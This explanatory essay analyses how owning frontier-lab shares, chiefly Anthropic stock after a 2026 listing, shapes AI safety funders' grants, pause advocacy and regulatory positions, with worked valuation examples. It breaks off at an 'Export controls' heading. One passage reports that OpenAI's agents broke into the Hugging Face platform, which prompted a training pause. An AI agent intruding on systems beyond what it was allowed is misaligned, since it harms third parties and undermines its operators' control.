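# Does owning shares in an AI lab push safety funders toward or away from safety?

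## What do safety funders own, and which of their decisions could it affect?

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Private donors fund much of this work, and many of them own shares in frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The overlap between donors and shareholders is largest at Anthropic. Researchers founded it in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, which they feared would not develop AI safely, and some of its first investors were already AI safety donors. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and those early holdings became some of the largest fortunes in philanthropy.

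People disagree about how owning shares in a lab affects donors' judgement. Some suspect that owners will favour the lab's growth and rules that burden its rivals, and will resist a pause (a halt or marked slowing of frontier AI development). Others answer that a catastrophe would make the shares worthless, and that a safer lab may earn more in the long run. The effect depends largely on who owns how much, when they can sell, and what they control. The funders include foundations, as well as founders, employees and investors who have promised shares to charity but not yet handed them over.

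### Shares, valuation and lock-up

A share is a fraction of a company that its owner can sell and that usually carries a vote. A stake, or equity, is a holding of shares or of rights to shares. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and they ended the first day of trading at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

A company's valuation is its share price multiplied by its number of shares, and shares can be counted in more than one way. At the first day's closing price, Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion counting only existing shares, or $1.8 trillion "fully diluted", according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. The fully diluted count adds shares that staff and others have a right to receive later. At the $83 price, the fully diluted valuation was about $1.5 trillion, the figure most reports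 use.

None of this is cash, and a large holder who sold in a hurry would probably get less than the paper value. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reported that only about 6 percent of the company trades freely, so the price of those shares sets the paper value of all the rest. The listing and a private sale to companies such as Google and Nvidia raised more than $107 billion in cash, but nearly all of it went to Anthropic. The seven founders sold a little over 23 million shares, which at $83 comes to just under $2 billion in total.

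Most insiders cannot sell much yet because of a lock-up, an agreement that stops them from selling for a fixed period after a listing. Anthropic's staff and directors could sell 10 percent of their locked shares on the first day, while the founders must keep most of theirs for 365 days. Staff may sell another 35 percent after the first quarterly results. From then on, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, most of them must commit in writing to the number of shares, the price and the date at least 30 days ahead, and many of them 60 days ahead. Many employees can neither sell nor donate most of their shares until spring 2027, according to an Associated Press report on KSL. So even a funder who wants to get rid of the stake will often have to make decisions for months while still holding it.

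### Who holds what

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, led Anthropic's first investment round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Anthropic named Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz among the other investors. Tallinn invested more the following year. He has not disclosed the size of his stake, according to Mint's *Who is Jaan Tallinn?* Forbes estimates that he invested about $60 million through his firm Metaplanet and now owns about 1.15 percent of the company, according to CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*. Forbes also estimates his fortune at a little over $20 billion. If these estimates are right, most of what he could give away is Anthropic stock.

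Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main backers of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes including global health, animal welfare and AI safety. In 2025 the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit, which they have not identified, so that they would not profit from it personally. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) valued the stake at $500 million, well before the price rose to its present level.

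The founders own far more. Each had between 241 and 245 million shares at the end of September, according to prospectus figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, or roughly $20 billion apiece at the listing price. Together they hold about 10 percent of the company, according to a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). They pledged in the filing to give 80 percent of their equity to charity, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported. The pledged equity is worth fourteen times what Coefficient Giving has directed in its whole history. The founders can revoke the pledge, because they keep the shares until they give them away.

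Employees of Anthropic, which has about 5,300 staff, have also pledged shares, and the company matches their pledges. It gives three shares for every one from longer-serving staff and one for every one from newer staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic has set aside more than 550 million shares to honour pledges made before 30 September. Some of the stock will pass through donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts where donors can't take back what they give but can still advise where it goes.

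Anthropic has also become a funder. Its Public Benefit Fund holds 5 percent of the company, nearly 850 million shares. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, and it may not pay for lobbying or political contributions, according to The News' *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*.

TechCrunch valued the staff and company gifts at about $95 a share. At the listing price of $83, the holdings compare like this:

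| Holder | Approximate value at $83 | Can the holder still keep the money? |
|---|---|---|
| Seven founders | $140 billion, of which $112 billion pledged | Yes, if they revoke the pledge |
| Public Benefit Fund | $71 billion | No, its stated purpose is public benefit |
| Shares set aside to match staff gifts | $46 billion | Only where staff do not give |
| Staff pledges | $20 billion | Yes, until they transfer the shares |
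| Jaan Tallinn | $15.6 billion | Yes |
| Moskovitz and Tuna's nonprofit | Undisclosed | No |

Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Charities that work on extreme poverty and animal welfare expect some of it too, and the fund's first commitment was $200 million to study AI's effect on workers. But even a small fraction would be large compared with the field's funding so far.

### The decisions at issue

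Owning shares in a lab could most obviously affect which groups a funder gives grants to. Some nonprofits test a lab's models or do research that the lab can use, while others campaign for the lab to stop. A funder with a stake in the lab might prefer the first kind. Transformer, a news site whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, predicts roughly this pattern for gifts from Anthropic staff in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

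In its policy on managing the risks of its models, Anthropic recommends that labs commission outside reviewers who have no financial interest in them. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy, has observed that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, refuses money from AI companies and their executives, while Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large labs. Several other safety groups have no published policy on gifts from lab employees.

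A stake could also affect which policies a funder backs in public, for example by signing an open letter, testifying for a bill, or paying for a campaign. The ban on political spending applies only to the Public Benefit Fund. Individual shareholders can give to whichever candidates they like, and Anthropic employees already do.

Outside investors have little voting power. The ordinary shares together carry 49.9 percent of the vote on general matters. One special share carries the other 50.1 percent, and the founders decide by majority how to use it. An investor with 1 percent of the ordinary shares therefore has about half a percent of the vote on these matters and can't outvote the founders. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, chooses most of the board.

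On the newsletter writer thezvi's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, employees can vote on certain special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. thezvi adds that staff and founders together can overrule the trust. If that is right, employees who pledge shares give up wealth but gain influence over the lab.

Funders also have to decide when to sell. A funder who sells early has money for grants now but gives up whatever the shares would have earned later. Founders also risk having less say in how the lab behaves, because a founder who sells too many shares can lose their place in the group that controls the special share.

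### Conflict of interest, and three ways it could work

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a secondary interest, such as wealth, could distort someone's judgement about a primary duty, whether or not it does. A safety funder's primary duty is to spend and speak in whatever way most reduces the danger from AI. By this definition, every holder in the table above has a conflict of interest as soon as they fund AI safety, except perhaps the Public Benefit Fund, whose duties are broader. Even a funder with $15 billion of lab shares and a flawless record of grants has a conflict, so having one doesn't show that a funder's judgement has been distorted. Anthropic takes the possibility of distortion seriously enough to want trustees with no financial interest in the company, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes.

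The distortion could work through three channels, which discussions of the topic often run together.

One way shares could affect a funder's decisions is through personal wealth. A founder with 243 million shares gains $243 million for every dollar the share price rises. A founder who honours the pledge keeps about $49 million of that, so the pledge weakens this influence but doesn't remove it. Moskovitz and Tuna removed it in their own case when they gave up ownership.

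Another is the size of the future donation budget. In the same example, the other $194 million goes to charity, so even a founder who wanted nothing for themselves would have a reason to care about the price. The effect could be strong for the Public Benefit Fund, which may receive a further 2 percent of the company, at the board's discretion, if the valuation rises by more than half from the listing price. A rise from $83 to about $124.50 would make the fund's existing 5 percent worth 1.5 times as much, and the extra 2 percent would bring the total to about 2.1 times the original value.

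I think this channel is the hardest to judge, because caring about the budget isn't necessarily a bias. If more money would prevent more harm, a conscientious funder should take the budget into account. The risk is that they give it too much weight, because they can easily check the budget, while the harm from a faster race between labs is diffuse and hard to estimate.

The third channel is the holder's beliefs. Owning shares may make some arguments more convincing to holders than they would otherwise be, without the holders noticing. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, has argued for measures that let companies reduce risk without slowing down. Critics call this motivated reasoning. It may be, but the argument could also be correct, and nobody can tell which from the argument alone. Giving away every share might not remove the bias, since a person's job, friends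 and marriage can also affect their beliefs.

### Compared with what?

To judge whether a stake pushes a funder toward or away from safety, compare the funder's choices with those the same person would make with the same wealth in assets unrelated to AI. The stake pushes toward safety if it leads to choices that reduce the danger more, and away from safety if it leads to choices that reduce it less.

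Other comparisons mislead. If Tallinn had never invested in Anthropic, he would be many billions of dollars poorer and would make fewer grants of every kind, so comparing him today with that alternative mostly measures the effect of being rich. Comparing Anthropic's shareholders with donors who never invested is also misleading, because the shareholders probably thought well of the lab before they owned any of it. A difference in opinion between the two groups may only reflect who chooses to invest.

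Few assets are completely "unrelated to AI". Intropic, a firm that analyses stock indices, expects index-tracking funds to buy up to 30 percent of the shares in Anthropic's offering by the end of the year, so an ordinary pension saver will soon own a very small share of the company. Government bonds or farmland are less tied to AI.

The same comparison applies to funders who hold AI shares on purpose. Mission hedging means investing so that a funder has more money if its cause turns out to need it more. Take a funder with $100 million who thinks fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. With bonds, she has $100 million either way. With AI shares, she has $160 million if progress is fast and $40 million if it is slow, which is also $100 million on average. Suppose a dollar does one unit of good if progress is slow and three if it is fast, because the danger is closer. Then the bonds produce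 200 million units of good on average, and the shares produce 260 million.

The calculation holds only if she can sell in time and the money can still buy something useful. It also leaves out any influence she has on the speed of AI. A funder who campaigns for a pause is working towards an outcome in which her own shares do badly. If she is consistent, she accepts that loss, much as a homeowner with fire insurance still hopes there is no fire, but she will have a smaller budget if she succeeds.

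Some investors hold such shares for reasons other than hedging. Tallinn said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". After a listing, a hedger should keep the shares for as long as they would pay off in the dangerous scenarios. But someone who bought in to keep indifferent investors out may achieve little by keeping them, now that anyone can buy Anthropic shares on the Nasdaq and the founders control the vote.

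## Would a pause in AI development cost a shareholder money?

A pause would probably cost a lab's shareholders money, but how much depends on who pauses and for how long. Shareholders have a strong financial reason to oppose a pause by their own lab alone. They have a much weaker reason to oppose one that binds every leading lab for a fixed time, which is roughly what lab leaders and employees called for in 2026.

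### How a delay lowers the value of a share

A share entitles its owner to part of a company's future profits. Investors value a dollar of profit less the later it arrives, because they could earn a return on the money in the meantime and because the profit may never come. The discount rate measures how much less they value it for each year of delay. At 15 percent a year, a high rate that suits a risky company, $115 of profit a year from now is worth $100 today, and so is $132.25 two years from now. The company should be worth roughly the sum of all its future profits, discounted this way.

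A delay costs shareholders money even if the company eventually earns every dollar it would have earned anyway, because profits are worth less today if they arrive later. Suppose an imaginary lab is worth 100, with 30 coming from its current products and 70 from models it has yet to build. If all the leading labs halt development for two years, this lab's current products keep earning, but the profits from its future models arrive two years late. At a discount rate of 15 percent a year, those future profits are now worth 52.9 instead of 70. The lab's total value falls to 82.9, a loss of about 17 percent for its shareholders.

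Now suppose that only this lab halts, and that its rivals use the two years to take half of what its future models would have earned. Half of 52.9 is about 26.5, so the lab is worth 56.5 and its shareholders have lost about 44 percent. The same arithmetic covers other cases:

| What happens | Present products | Future models | Total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 30 | 70 | 100 | none |
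| This lab halts for a month and loses no customers | 30 | 69.2 | 99.2 | 1% |
| All leading labs halt for two years | 30 | 52.9 | 82.9 | 17% |
| Only this lab halts for two years | 30 | 26.5 | 56.5 | 44% |
| Governments ban new models for ten years | 30 | 17.3 | 47.3 | 53% |
| Governments ban new models and investors expect no end | 30 | 0 | 30 | 70% |

The results depend heavily on how much of a lab's value comes from future models. For Anthropic, the assumed share of 70 percent may be too low. Before the listing, its owners hoped for a $2 trillion valuation based on a forecast of $190 to $200 billion in revenue for 2028, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was under $5 billion. If future models account for 90 percent of a lab's value, the joint halt costs a shareholder 22 percent and the solitary halt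 costs 56 percent.

### What the example leaves out

Training a new model is expensive, and a pause postpones the expense. The example already accounts for part of this, because the 70 is profit after the cost of building future models. But some training spending only keeps a lab level with its rivals, and if every lab stops, none of them has to spend that money. Computing is the largest cost. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion in 2025 on the capacity to train and run its models, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

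But Anthropic would struggle to save much of that. *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, published by TechCentral.ie, reported that since late 2025 the company has committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, which it owes however business goes. During a pause it could use the spare capacity to serve more customers, if there were enough, but it couldn't simply return the capacity. The big technology companies have more freedom. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, expects that if progress slowed, Microsoft, Amazon and Google would stop building data centres and collect returns on their existing ones. A pause might therefore hurt a funder who holds shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, less than one who holds shares in Anthropic.

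Competition matters more than training costs. In a cartel, companies that would normally compete agree to hold back, and each earns more. A joint slowdown could have a similar effect whatever its purpose, because each lab could sell its models for longer before better ones replaced them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing would benefit established companies such as Anthropic. In the example, shareholders lose nothing from the two-year joint halt if it makes their lab's share of later profits about a third larger than it would otherwise have been.

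Whether a pause would cost a shareholder money depends on who has to stop. Makers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, trail makers of closed models by only about four months on average, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by TechCentral.ie. They also charge much less. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* suggests that a pause might even benefit Anthropic if these competitors also had to slow down. If they didn't, a two-year pause would give them more than enough time to catch up, and shareholders would lose nearly as much if the leading American labs paused together as they would if their own lab paused alone.

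The example also assumes that the lab's current products keep all their value, which is doubtful if it pauses alone. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, so its customers evidently move to new models quickly. If pausing alone also cost the lab in the example half the value of its current products, its total loss would be nearly 60 percent.

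Joel Brookhart of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI companies, however, expects no "material slowdown" in growth from a pause, and Hindustan Times argues that existing models are already intelligent enough for most business customers. Both views are compatible with the 80 percent figure, because customers who leave an old model for a newer one may be willing to keep the old one when no lab is offering anything newer. That is a reason to expect current products to keep selling if all labs pause together, but it should not reassure shareholders of a lab that pauses alone, since its customers could still switch to a rival's newer model.

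A shareholder therefore stands to lose the most from an open-ended ban, and the next most from a long halt by their own lab alone. A joint halt with an end date would cause a moderate loss, though it might bring a gain if it also held back cheaper competitors. A halt of a few weeks would cost the shareholder very little.

Safety funders mostly can't order a lab to stop, but they can pay for campaigns and policy work. These usually aim at rules for every lab, so the joint halt and the ban are the relevant cases. In the example, a two-year joint halt would reduce Jaan Tallinn's estimated $15.6 billion stake by about $2.7 billion, which would still leave him a very large budget for grants. A ban that investors expected to be permanent would reduce it by about $11 billion. A stake therefore gives a funder some reason to avoid funding groups that want a temporary joint pause, and much more reason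 to avoid funding groups that want frontier development to stop indefinitely.

### Anthropic drops its promise to stop alone

Anthropic's most expensive promise for its shareholders was to pause development, regardless of what rivals did, if it couldn't keep its models safe. It made the promise in 2023 in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026.

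Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who oversees the policy, gave his reasons in Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*. Anthropic had hoped its promise would lead to legislation or a treaty, but neither had come. He argued that if the company stopped training frontier models while others went ahead, it would lose credibility when it talked about risks, and that staying at the frontier also lets it do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic will still hold itself to the original commitments if it has a substantial lead over its rivals.

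This is close to what a shareholder would have wanted. The revised policy drops the promise to pause alone where that would be expensive and keeps it where rivals are too far behind to take much business. The potential loss in dollars had also grown. techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it dropped it. A 44 percent loss would have been under $2 billion at the earlier valuation and about $165 billion at the later one. The blog doesn't claim that the valuation caused the change, and the timing alone doesn't show that it did. Whether Kaplan's argument is sound also doesn't depend on whether anyone at Anthropic owns shares.

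Holden Karnofsky, a company insider who helped design the policy, also wrote that the old commitments had created pressure to underplay the models' capabilities in internal risk assessments. If staff had found a model dangerous, the company would have had to stop, so they had a reason not to find danger. The pressure may not have come from their shares, since people can want to keep working on a model for many reasons, but a conflict of interest would produce the same kind of distortion.

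### The calls for everyone to slow down

Anthropic gave up the idea of pausing alone. But on 4 June it became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety* reported that Anthropic argued the world should be able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development if safety work needed more time. Three days before the call, Anthropic had announced that it had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing.

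In July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed it when Axios reported on it. They urged the American government to back an international framework that could slow AI development, and acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one lab from slowing down alone. Many of the signatories presumably own shares in their employers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording.

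Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* sets out the three steps he proposed. First, independent evaluators would get the same access to a lab's systems as its employees. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, with governments involved where necessary. Third, democracies would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step.

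Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also backed Amodei, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold what they develop from public release. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

The plan needed help from governments that turned it down. Donald Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and according to Alberto, Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had ruled out a pause a few days before the essay, on the ground that China wouldn't join one.

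Anthropic released a new flagship model, Opus 5.5, ten days after the essay. It explained that the call to slow down applied to future models that could fully automate AI research, not to current ones. It expected labs to be able to train such models soon. The distinction is real, though also convenient for Anthropic's revenue. The proposal could still hurt shareholders. On thezvi's reading of the listing documents, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A binding limit on models that can automate AI research would restrict the part of the business that accounts for most of its value.

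OpenAI paused training of new models after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and later resumed. At the end of September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due in October, over safety concerns. OpenAI made both pauses alone, which the example suggests shareholders should dislike, but they were short or partial. A month's delay costs the imaginary lab less than 1 percent if its customers stay. The pauses show that a lab with large commercial interests will accept a small loss without waiting for others, but not whether it would accept a large one.

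### What the market did

Monday 14 September was investors' first chance to respond to Amodei's essay. That morning an index of American chip companies fell almost 6 percent, while Alphabet rose almost 2 percent, Microsoft 1.6 percent and Meta about 1.4 percent, as Roytburg reported in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (2026). Amazon fell about 1.6 percent. In Seoul, Samsung fell 3.8 percent and the memory-chip maker SK Hynix more than 5 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Chip Stocks Slide After Anthropic Calls For AI Industry Slowdown*.

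The split roughly fits Luria's argument. Companies that sell equipment for AI lose if their customers stop buying, while companies that buy it could save money. Shares in Alphabet, which owns both a frontier lab and part of Anthropic, went up.

However, one day's prices are weak evidence. Roytburg notes that oil had risen above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds had reached 5 percent, and investors expected interest rates to rise. Luria himself doubted that a slowdown was under way, since no lab had announced a moratorium on training. Share prices that day reflected, at most, a somewhat higher chance of a pause.

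No standalone frontier lab had publicly traded shares, so the closest substitute was SoftBank, a large shareholder in OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) reports that SoftBank's shares fell 11 percent. But Altman had said over the same weekend that OpenAI wouldn't list that year, and SoftBank's investors may have minded the delayed listing more than the prospect of delayed research.

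The essay seems to have barely affected Anthropic's own valuation. Investors were still talking of $2 trillion at the end of September, more than two weeks later. The figure fell to about $1.5 trillion after the company disclosed financial details at an investor event, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Anthropic's quarterly growth had slowed from 145 to 45 percent. Slower growth hurt the valuation much more visibly than a chief executive's request to slow down, perhaps because investors didn't expect anyone to grant the request.

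### Did the owners ask for something that would cost them?

On one reading, Amodei's warning and proposals went against his financial interests. His stake was worth roughly $20 billion at the listing price. On the example's numbers, a two-year joint halt would reduce that by about $3.4 billion, including some $700 million from the part he hasn't pledged to charity. He also spoke at an awkward time. Hindustan Times reported speculation that the banks handling the listing might lower the price or postpone the sale. A public warning of this kind could also hurt shareholders more than the measures he proposed, since frightened politicians might halt development altogether or freeze data centre construction.

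The opposite reading is that a conditional call for limits costs nothing until somebody meets the conditions. Amodei asked for limits that needed help from the US government and eventually the Chinese government, and neither agreed. Karpf observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow. He adds in a shorter piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the listing. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, made a related complaint that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

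"Nothing" is a slight exaggeration. Suppose the essay raised the chance of a two-year joint halt by three percentage points. The expected loss is 3 percent of the 17 percent loss from a halt, or about half a percent of the value of the shares. For Amodei that is about $100 million, of which he would bear $20 million himself if he honours his pledge. If the essay also raised the chance of a permanent ban by one point, his expected loss would grow by $140 million, again mostly money meant for charity. These sums are small relative to his $20 billion fortune, but $20 million is still more than most people would give up to make an argument.

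The owners' calls for a pause may have been sincere, even though the sceptics are right that the owners risked little by making them. Someone who owned no shares and cared only about safety might also want a joint pause and reject a solitary one, for Kaplan's reason that one lab stopping does little good if the others continue. Since self-interest and concern for safety are both reasons to insist that other labs pause too, the owners' insistence on this doesn't show which one motivated them.

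Unconditional spending is better evidence, and there has been a little. Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, according to The American Conservative. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in a single quarter.

At the end of November, after the listing, Amodei also published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out principles for AI legislation and voluntary steps by Anthropic. He would have had less reason to write a sequel if the September essay had been only an advertisement for the share sale. But he still had some reason to care how investors saw the company, because the lock-up stops the founders from selling most of their shares until late 2027.

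## Does a stake reward regulation that burdens rival labs?

Most AI laws require labs to publish safety plans, report accidents or pay for audits, but don't stop anyone from training models. A law like this can make a lab's shares more valuable if it costs the lab's rivals more than it costs the lab, so a funder with a stake could profit from the regulation they pay campaigners to promote. Shareholders stand to gain little in this way from the state laws passed in America so far, because those laws spare small companies. They stand to gain more from export controls on chips.

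### How a costly rule can enrich a company

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes how a company can gain by making business more expensive for its competitors. Cutting prices to drive out a rival is costly for a large company, because it loses money on more sales than a small one does. A legal standard may cost the large company almost nothing and still exclude its rivals. Even rivals that survive will produce less, which lets the large company raise its price or take some of their customers.

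Their model has one dominant company and many small ones. At its existing level of output, the dominant company profits from a rule if

own cost increase < rivals' cost increase ÷ (1 + e ÷ ((1 − s) × f))

The dominant company's cost increase is measured in average cost per unit, and its rivals' increase in the cost of producing one more unit. The dominant company's market share is s. When the price rises by 1 percent, customers buy e percent less and the rivals offer f percent more. If s is 60 percent, e is 1 and f is 2, a rule that adds $1 to the rivals' costs raises the price by $1 divided by 2.25, or about 44 cents. The dominant company then gains if the rule adds less than that to its own costs.

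Safety rules fit this model imperfectly, because most of their costs are fixed. A safety plan costs about the same to write for a thousand customers as for a hundred million. It doesn't make the next customer more expensive to serve, so it gives small labs no reason to charge more. The large lab gains only if the fixed cost makes some rivals close or keeps new ones from starting. In *Raising rivals fixed costs*, Hviid and Olczak calculate the range of fixed costs for which this strategy is profitable.

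Suppose a law costs every lab $50 million a year. That is about 0.08 percent of annual revenue for a lab that takes in $60 billion, roughly Anthropic's size, and about 8 percent for a lab that takes in $600 million. The small lab might well close. But if the large lab keeps 25 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, it must gain $200 million a year of the small lab's business to recover its own $50 million.

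Either result would make little difference to the large lab's shareholders. A cost of $50 million a year forever, discounted at 15 percent, has a present value of about $333 million, or 0.02 percent of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation. Jaan Tallinn's share of the loss would be about $3.5 million.

Keeping out a future competitor would be worth more. Suppose a rule makes a newcomer one percentage point less likely to take a tenth of Anthropic's value. That is worth 0.1 percent of the company, or $1.5 billion, and Tallinn's share of that would be about $16 million. A purely selfish investor in his position would pay $10 million for a campaign certain to bring in the rule, but not for one with a one-in-ten chance of success.

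Coate and Kleit accept that the method can work but call its practical uses "extremely limited", after finding that the facts of two well-known cases didn't fit the theory's requirements. But they were writing about competition law, and a legislature can impose costs on a whole industry more easily than one company can.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Also in 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* how such rules win political support. He had reviewed proposed regulations for the American government and expected companies to oppose the expensive ones, but some companies were afraid he would get rid of those rules.

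Yandle's example was laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws because they object to drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support the laws because closing legal sellers removes their competition for a day.

In Yandle's story, the Baptists and the bootleggers are separate groups. A safety funder with a stake in a lab can be both at once, and may not know which motive is stronger. But Sunday closing may still reduce drunkenness even though bootleggers profit from it, and an AI law may still reduce danger even if the funder profits.

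Those two questions, who pays and whether the rule works, give four cases:

| | Rule costs rivals more | Rule costs the funder's own lab more |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule reduces risk** | Funder profits from a good rule | Funder loses from a good rule |
| **Rule doesn't reduce risk** | Funder profits from a useless rule | Funder loses from a useless rule |

Suppose the funder's lab already protects its models well against theft and its rivals don't. A law requiring good security would make the world safer and the funder richer. But if the lab has the most capable model, a law requiring outside tests before the release of very capable models would cost it more than its rivals, and the funder would have a financial reason to oppose a safety measure.

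The effect is reversed for useless rules. A funder with shares in a large lab could profit from a long licence application that nobody reads, if small rivals couldn't afford to complete it. If only the largest labs had to complete it, the funder would have a financial reason to oppose it and would be right to do so.

So a stake pushes a funder toward safety in two of the cases and away from it in the other two. Real choices are usually less stark, because a policy group can work on only a few of the many rules that would do some good. A funder with a stake might support the useful rule that costs the lab least, and a better one might never get funded. Nobody would notice anything wrong with the grant, since it paid for a useful rule.

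### State laws that exempt small companies

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Smaller developers that train such models must report serious incidents too, but otherwise have to publish only basic facts, such as a model's release date and intended uses. One of the law's stated aims is "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

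The revenue threshold removes much of the effect that the theory of rivals' costs predicts. A lab earning $400 million avoids the main duties, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google must meet them. The lab earning $600 million is worst off because it is just large enough for those duties to apply. Even so, its costs are probably far below the $50 million in the example. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the bill as "very light-touch".

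Legislators weakened the bill as it advanced. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee wrote that these changes addressed opponents' concerns. Anthropic supported the amended bill, while two trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. The higher threshold exempted more start-ups, so a lab that wanted to use the bill against them would have had little reason to support the amended version.

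Anthropic may still have gained a small advantage over its large rivals. It already published the kind of plan SB 53 requires, so complying cost it almost nothing, while a large lab that had published less had more work to do. This resembles Salop and Scheffman's standard that costs the dominant company nothing, except that the companies SB 53 burdens are also large.

The exemption may also make the law less safe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, partly because it covered only the most expensive models, and he warned that smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. In SB 53, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day need further legislation. If they do, stricter rules on small companies would both reduce risk and burden Anthropic's rivals. Outsiders would find it hard to trust an Anthropic shareholder's request for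 such rules, even if the request was right.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. California and New York have no such requirement. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These are small sums for Anthropic, which recently earned $3 million in less than half an hour.

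OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois law, though its main new burden falls on companies like them. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* takes the endorsements as a sign that the leading labs don't expect compliance to be onerous. The American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposed the law.

A lab might also accept a mild law to avoid a harsher one. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, offered national transparency requirements in return for a moratorium on state AI laws. But Transformer argues that each new state law has instead raised the minimum that campaigners will accept from Congress. If that is right, supporting SB 315 made stricter rules for Anthropic and OpenAI more likely.

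More developers will come under these laws as computing gets cheaper. Only a handful of models now exceed the 10^26 threshold, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Low-revenue developers would still have only the lighter duties.

### Export controls

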